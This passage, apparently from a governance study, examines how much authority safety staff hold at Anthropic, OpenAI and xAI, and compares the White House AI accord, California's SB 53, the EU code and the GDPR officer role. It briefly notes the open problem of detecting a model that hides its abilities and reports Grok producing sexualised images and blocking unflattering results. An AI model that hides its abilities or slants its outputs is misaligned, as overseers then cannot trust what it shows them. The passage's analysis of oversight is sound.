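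The assessors cannot stop a launch or a training run. Their influence comes from publishing their findings. They also do not report to anyone at OpenAI, so an executive who dislikes a finding cannot reassign them or end their careers. An employee who emails a warning to executives has neither advantage. If Apollo had sent the spring's warning about monitoring, the executives could still have put the schedule first, but they would have known that the public might read about it within months.

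## Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI's safety staff had to persuade executives who were also racing to release products. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, so safety staff at Anthropic work for people who share their worries. Elon Musk argued in February 2026 that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, needs no separate safety department because safety is everyone's job.

### The officer, the trust and the reporting channels

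Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. It lists thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger protections if a model acquires them. One is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a chemical or biological weapon. Another is the ability to replace Anthropic's own researchers.

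An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer administers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models and makes sure the safety work has enough resources. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, then decide whether the report's assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead.

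The officer therefore has stop authority but shares it with the chief executive. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them and no rule that only the board can dismiss the officer, which could matter in a dispute like Paul Moore's at HBOS.

After the two have decided, they send the report and their colleagues' criticisms to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects directors, and its members have no financial stake in Anthropic. It can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies already create. This check is sensible because almost any company can make that argument. If five companies were equally reckless,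 each could truthfully say that the other four created 80% of the risk.

Employees who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the complaint is about the officer, the choices must include a director. Anthropic promises to investigate, keep a record, update the board every quarter and protect the employee from retaliation. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who never sent his email about Columbia, had no comparable reporting channel or protections.

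These channels handle breaches of the policy, however, so they don't help an employee who thinks Anthropic is following the policy faithfully but that the policy is too weak. Fewer employees can also now check the company's reasoning. Until July, Anthropic was required to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, but now it is required to show them to only 200 people. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

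### A threshold in use

The best-known use of a threshold came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Its staff had not established that the model could significantly help someone make a weapon, but they could no longer rule it out. Since October 2024, the policy had required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so doubt was a reason for stronger protections. NASA's managers, by contrast, had treated doubt about the damage to Columbia's wing as a reason not to act.

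Anthropic applied a set of protections it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included software that screens conversations for dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users. The company also paid outsiders to find ways around the filters and tightened security around the files that contain the trained model.

The decision was easier to accept than a ban would have been, because Anthropic could still release the model. The company had prepared the protections in advance, which kept D low in the inequality epL > D. OpenAI later also treated doubt as a reason for caution with Astra.

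On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also relaxed the standard, deciding that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Until then it had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The company argued that a weapon was more likely to come from many people tricking a public model into helping them than from an employee stealing the model. That may be right, but relaxing a standard just before applying it gives people reason to suspect that the company could not have met the old one. Changing standards only at scheduled reviews, as suggested earlier for Google's reliability targets, would avoid this problem.

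### The promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy had committed Anthropic to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second list alone. It still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained,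 and its own protections are worse than theirs. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The policy argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models.

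Suppose that four companies each create a 1% chance of catastrophe in a year, independently of one another, for a total of about 3.9%. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 3.0%. The pause raises the total only if it makes each of the other three at least a third more dangerous. At 1.5% each, for example, the total would be 4.4%. For its argument to hold, Anthropic therefore has to show not only that its competitors would keep going, but also that they would behave worse if it stopped or that its own presence makes them safer.

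In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Many now expected it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. The critics have a good point about timing, because Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before keeping it had required any sacrifice. By the company's account, the situation it feared, in which it paused while others pressed ahead, had not yet arisen. Lehman's risk limits also lasted only until they would have constrained the firm.

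In Anthropic's defence, it may be worse for a company to make a promise it would break under pressure than to admit that it will not keep the promise. The new policy added the Risk Reports and public goals for safety against which Anthropic must grade itself. In April the company gave the trust its powers over outside reviews, and added that it might still pause in situations the policy does not cover.

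But the revision took a useful rule away from the safety staff. A researcher who thought the protections were inadequate could previously point to a written commitment to stop. That researcher may now also have to win an argument about what OpenAI or a Chinese company would do next, a subject on which safety staff have no special expertise.

### When the chief executive agrees with the critics

Some staff had lost confidence by then. A week before the revision, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for building safeguards had publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic.

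The resignation that attracted the most attention was Jacob Coxon's. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, so he was hard to dismiss as a safety specialist defending his own department. On 8 September he left Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight.

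Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, but the company kept developing more powerful models. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) concluded that the disagreement had never been about the facts.

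In terms of the inequality epL > D, Anthropic's leaders accept that p and L are alarmingly high. But the company's policy is based on the assumption that competitors would carry on, which lowers e, the chance that a delay would prevent the harm. Safety staff can therefore have a lot of legitimacy inside the company and still fail to stop anything.

They can at least speak openly. Hubinger was still running alignment science in late November, more than two months after publicly agreeing with Coxon. That contrasts with the fear that the three dismissals caused at OpenAI, though one senior researcher's experience does not show that a junior employee could do the same.

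*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes another source of influence, the scarcity of top AI researchers. Companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. Anthropic's researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's president scrapped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

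This influence depends on being hard to replace, and most safety staff are not. Even elite researchers may lose it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that can do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. If the company builds one, its researchers will lose much of their bargaining power at a time when their objections may matter most.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees reportedly no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others to stop training new ones. Several people said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models feared executives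 would put profits first.

Two dozen anonymous sources can show that the dispute is real, but not how many employees share these fears. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. That delay is better evidence than a general promise, but it would be more persuasive if Anthropic had said how long it lasted and who asked for it.

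Anthropic has also recently gone public. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) reports that Amodei said after the listing that the company would not speed up until it was confident its models were safe and under human control, and that he would not give in to business pressure. New shareholders may still press the company to move faster.

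### Six outsiders with company laptops

Amodei's promise of outside access took effect on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore gave employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator, which would study the evidence and publish its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace.

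Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, gives the main terms:

- METR's staff can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.
- Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.
- Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories chosen in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built.
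- METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

The second of these terms may help employees the most. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its employees to talk to METR's team. An employee who has lost an argument with a manager can show METR the evidence without leaking it or resigning, and the manager knows that METR may publish a conclusion.

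Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected the comparison in September, arguing that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The second objection is correct, since bank examiners get their powers from the law. But if Anthropic ended the arrangement, people would notice and ask why.

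Gyges also doubted METR's independence, because METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having relatives, partners or housemates at the company, but it does not bar friends. Friendship may make people more willing to confide in an evaluator, but may also make the evaluator gentler.

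METR had already influenced what Anthropic published. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February Risk Report and expected the public version to change as a result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Its right to redact any non-public information from this assessment was much broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. METR could still disclose its main conclusions and say which of them rested on the removed evidence.

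Even so, readers learned of an estimate that Anthropic had not given them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

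The scaling policy also uses a factor of two. One of its tests for automated research is whether AI progress has doubled in pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If the combined effect of more computing power and better methods normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) to meet this test. Faster research does not necessarily speed up progress by the same amount, and the threshold has other conditions, so 1.97 does not mean that Anthropic had almost crossed it. But crossing it would make outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted Risk Report, so the company had a reason to prefer a figure below two. METR could publish the number, while an employee who thought the public wording too reassuring could have complained only inside the company.

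### "Everyone's job" at xAI

xAI did once have a safety team. Norman Mu, who led safety work on how its models reason, wrote when he left that the team had produced the company's first risk management framework, its first model cards (public descriptions of a model's behaviour) and several rounds of safety training. Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, also left. On 10 February 2026 Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led research and safety, announced his departure. By then half of the founders had gone, according to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*.

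These departures had several causes. Ba thanked Musk publicly, and a former employee quoted in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* complained that all AI companies were building the same boring thing. Musk said he had let some people go to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. But two former employees told The Verge that colleagues had become disillusioned with the company's disregard for safety. One said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* reports that the other said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as censorship. Both were anonymous, and at least one had left before the latest departures and may not have known how the company worked by then.

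Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety". He dismissed the alternative as a "fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". CryptoRank reports that he cited Tesla and SpaceX as proof that a business can make safe products without a large, independent safety department.

Part of this argument is sound. Meyer and Rowan made a similar point about offices that exist to satisfy outsiders, and Musk's description would have been accurate for NASA's safety staff before Columbia. But he could also have given a powerless department authority. When Microsoft dispersed its security staff in 2014, it kept a central process that every product team had to follow. At xAI, the new structure reportedly had no safety function, and former staff said engineers sometimes released changes without the usual tests.

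The comparison with cars and rockets also leaves out the outsiders who check them. American regulators can order recalls of unsafe cars, and SpaceX needs a government licence to launch. NASA decides whether its astronauts may fly in a SpaceX capsule. Cars and rockets tend to fail where engineers can see it, and they often harm the customers who paid for them, whereas a chatbot can harm people who have never used it.

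People used Grok to make more than a million sexualised images, including fake pictures of real women and of children. It was possible to foresee this harm without a theory of catastrophic risk and to detect it without a sophisticated test. The harm was frequent and easy to count, so a rule like Google's error budget could have shut the feature down after a tiny fraction of those images. The rule would have required someone with the job of counting the images and the authority to enforce it.

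Earlier, in February 2025, Grok blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). Google's reliability engineers avoid blaming individuals after an incident, partly because blame distracts from asking why nobody caught the mistake. That question matters even more in a company that relies on every engineer's judgment.

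Making safety everyone's job also requires managers to listen when an engineer raises a problem. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says in a lawsuit that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety in developing Grok. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before a planned presentation on safety to its leaders. If Kim's account is true, xAI punished an engineer for raising safety concerns, though Musk later said safety was everyone's job.

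## Laws and pledges that require an internal safety function

In February 2026 Elon Musk called separate safety departments fake. On 29 September he signed a White House accord in which six companies, including xAI (by then part of SpaceX), promised to have an internal team check their safety controls. Outsiders can evidently get a company to create such a team, but getting executives and engineers to listen to it is harder. Since 2018 the European Union has used the law to try to protect one kind of internal critic, the data protection officer. That role is the closest precedent for the teams that AI companies are now setting up.

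### An officer whom nobody may instruct

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires public bodies to appoint a data protection officer. Companies must also appoint one if their main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data, such as health records, on a large scale. The officer advises colleagues on the law and checks whether they follow it.

Article 38 of the GDPR gives the data protection officer protections that few safety staff have. Nobody may tell the officer how to do the job, and the employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The employer must provide enough resources and involve the officer early in anything that concerns personal data. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever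 is higher.

The officer has no authority to stop a project, but the company must be able to show that it complies with the law. Before a risky project, such as scanning shoppers' faces, the company must assess the danger and ask for the officer's advice. It may reject the advice, although official guidelines recommend recording why. If the company cannot reduce a remaining high risk, it must consult the national data protection authority, which can forbid the project. The officer is also that authority's contact inside the company. An officer who loses an argument can therefore turn to a regulator, an option that Rodney Rocha at NASA and Carlos Gomez Uribe at Facebook did not have.

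In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a German company that had dismissed its data protection officer after about six months, saying that it was restructuring and moving the work to an outside firm. Article 38 forbids only dismissal for doing the job, so it would allow a dismissal in a genuine restructuring. German law requires a serious reason for any dismissal. The court allowed this stricter rule, provided that companies could still remove an officer who was unqualified or neglected the work. The German rule closes a large gap, because an employee can seldom prove that a reorganisation was really a punishment. Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI all broke up safety teams in reorganisations.

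In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the court considered a data protection officer who also chaired the company's works council, which represents employees. It held that officers may have other duties, but not duties that involve deciding why and how the company uses personal data, because they would then be checking their own decisions. A similar rule would have barred the NASA manager from giving the independent assessment of his own activities before each shuttle launch. Berlin's data protection authority had already fined a retail company €525,000 in 2022 because its officer also managed two firms that processed data for it.

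In 2023, 25 national authorities investigated how data protection officers fared in practice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the authorities, found the results encouraging. Most officers said they had the skills they needed, had clear tasks and could act independently, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). But EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) also reports that some organisations had not appointed an officer although the law required one. Others gave their officers too few resources, conflicting duties or no direct access to top management.

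The encouraging answers probably make the officers' position look better than it is. The authorities that asked the questions can fine the officers' employers, so an officer who admitted to taking instructions would have been reporting the company. Independence is also a poor measure of influence, since an officer whom everyone ignores receives no instructions either. The number of projects that changed after an officer objected would be a more useful measure.

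### Four layers and five deadlines

The White House accord is far shorter than the privacy law. It runs to two pages, one of them for signatures, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Donald Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

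1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They should also ensure that models do not break into other systems.

2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work "as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.

3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.

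4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan lists them:

| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety team |
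| 31 December 2026 | Engaged an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Published a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Brought its board committee together to check compliance (an aim, not a promise) |

Each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply, which is an odd order. The board committee will probably meet before the auditor has found anything, and Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing. An early meeting could still be useful if the directors spend it deciding what the auditor should examine.

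The words "as intended" may be a more lasting problem. If a company intends to review 1% of what its AI agents do, and does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended, even though nobody reviews the other 99%. Common standards would help. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body to write them. Companies could still jointly choose a standard that suits them, though no single company could do so alone.

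The accord does not define an independent auditor either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or leave the worst risks out of the audit and then publish a favourable report. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties, state what they excluded and have other professionals review their work. She runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from strict rules on who may carry them out, but her point about scope is sound. Credit Suisse had several units watching for the kind of risk that Archegos posed, and customers who knew only that the units existed would have been badly misled.

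### What the companies did not promise

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the administration had announced no way to enforce it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A president can pressure companies in other ways, but that pressure depends on his mood and priorities, so safety staff can hardly rely on it.

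The accord also doesn't give anyone stop authority. The companies promised to fix problems, but not to delay a launch or a test until they had done so. A safety team needs stop authority when fixing a problem would delay the release. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", which would make stop authority unnecessary if it were always true.

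On the day the executives signed the accord, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in. The accord might have helped them a little, because staff who ran the monitoring could have reported to a board committee, which could have told the executives to improve the monitoring. But the tests could have gone ahead in the meantime. The accord also does not protect staff, so the executives could have dismissed the two employees without violating it.

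The accord's defenders can fairly call it a first step, as Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did, since the text leaves room for later laws. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The accord may therefore change little at Anthropic, which already reports to its board on risk and has evaluators working inside the company. It could change more at xAI, where former staff said no safety function was left.

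Others would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told reporters that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Liability would help a safety team by raising what its colleagues stand to lose from a failure. The product manager in the opening example bore a tenth of the cost of a failure and would delay a launch only if the risk was above 20%. If lawsuits made her bear half the cost, she would delay if the risk was above 4%. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But courts are slow, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

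### Protection for staff who speak up

Unlike the White House accord, California's SB 53 protects safety staff who raise concerns. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at the most advanced AI developers. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's safety rules, if they have reasonable cause to believe so. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

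An employee who sues has to show that speaking up contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This greatly helps someone whose employer blames a reorganisation or a minor breach of the rules. But it doesn't settle the original dispute, and the model may have been on sale for two years by the time a researcher wins compensation.

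Large developers must also let these staff report concerns anonymously. Each month the company must tell the person who reported a concern what it is doing about it, and each quarter it must inform its directors. Regular updates make it harder for the company to merely placate staff, because it has to keep accounting for each concern. Anthropic's scaling policy provides a similar channel, so part of what Anthropic promises is now a legal duty.

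The law leaves out many of the people in the previous two sections. It would probably not have covered Jacob Coxon, because he trained models and did not assess risks. The list of people staff may safely speak to does not include outside evaluators. OpenAI's three dismissed researchers disputed what they could share with such evaluators, and SB 53 would not by itself have protected those conversations. An employee may also struggle to link a specific problem, such as missing logs, to a disaster on the scale the law requires.

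The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, deals more directly with a safety team's place in the company. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which carries fines. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to divide responsibility for the risks of its most capable models. Executives manage the risks, a board committee oversees that work, and internal or external auditors check it. A senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work and may not also run research or product development. That rule would have prevented the arrangement at Lehman Brothers, where the risk function reported for a time to the head of a business line.

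Companies that sign also agree to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule could have helped OpenAI's superalignment team, although "enough" is easier to dispute than the 20% of computing power that team was promised. The code also calls for a "healthy risk culture" and suggests signs of one, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. It prohibits retaliation against workers who take concerns about these risks to the authorities. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but signed the much looser White House accord a year later.

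| | Data protection officer | White House accord | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears from the staff? | Top management | A board committee | Managers, with quarterly reports to directors | A board committee |
| Can the safety staff stop a launch? | No | No | No | No |
| What protects them? | No dismissal for doing the job | Nothing | No retaliation for reporting catastrophic risks | No retaliation for informing authorities |
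| What happens if the company breaks the rule? | Fines | No set penalty | Employees can sue | Possible fines under the AI Act |

None of the four gives safety staff the power to stop a launch. Legislators may reasonably hesitate to give an employee a veto over the company's products, since that person could be wrong or might use the veto to win other arguments. The privacy law shows an alternative by limiting the officer to advice and giving the regulator the power to forbid.

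### The case for internal auditors

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had recommended separating duties before the EU adopted its code. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), he described how AI companies could adopt the three lines of defence that banks use, with research and product teams in the first line and internal auditors in the third. He argued that spelling out these duties would expose risks that each group had assumed another was handling, and would help directors supervise executives.

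Schuett made a fuller case for the auditors in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board and are independent of senior management. If a company promises to test every model for hacking skills before release, for example, an auditor can, without repeating the safety team's tests, check whether staff tested the final version and had time to do it properly, and whether the results reached the people who approved the launch. Auditors could also receive complaints from staff who do not trust their own managers.

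This would help part-time directors such as those on OpenAI's safety committee. An internal auditor with access to the testing records could have told them in the spring of 2026 that monitoring was inadequate, and the two employees would not have had to rely on emailing executives.

Schuett acknowledged that auditing adds friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that does not work. The last problem is especially serious for AI. A bank's auditor can compare a loan file with long-established practice, but researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Without a good standard, auditors may end up checking only that forms were completed. Schuett argues that AI companies should at least adopt what other industries already do before inventing something better.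 That is persuasive for simple failures, such as a test that nobody ran, but much less so for a test that measured the wrong thing.

The accord's second layer looks a lot like internal audit, because the team checks whether other people's controls work. But the companies did not promise to make the team independent of the managers it checks. A company could staff the team with engineers who report to the head of product and still keep its promise.

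### Offices that exist to satisfy the rule

Laws of this kind may simply produce more of the ceremonial offices that Meyer and Rowan described. In the best test so far, banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer under the Dodd-Frank Act became no safer as a result. The White House accord is especially open to this problem because its terms are vague, nobody inspects the companies on the government's behalf, and a company can meet the December deadlines by naming a team and signing a contract.

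The data protection officer is better protected. Authorities can inspect the post and fine the company, and courts have decided what counts as a conflict of interest. But five years after the law took effect, investigators still found officers without enough resources or access to management. Inspectors can verify a reporting line or a job description much more easily than whether anyone listens to the officer, so companies have most reason to get the reporting line and job description right.

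A symbolic office can also gain real authority. Many of the compliance officers whom Treviño and colleagues interviewed owed their jobs to outside pressure and then worked to win acceptance. A legal duty gives such officers a reason to be included in decisions and an answer to colleagues who call their work overhead. But if "the law requires it" is their only answer, colleagues will do the minimum required, as some banks apparently did.

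Regulators could look for decoupling by checking what happened to individual objections. If managers had overruled a third of a safety team's serious objections without giving a reason, an inspector who read ten of those objections chosen at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one such case (1 − (2/3)¹⁰). This check takes far less expertise than judging whether a model is dangerous. It works only if the company recorded the objections, so a law would also have to require a log and let staff add to it without a manager's permission.
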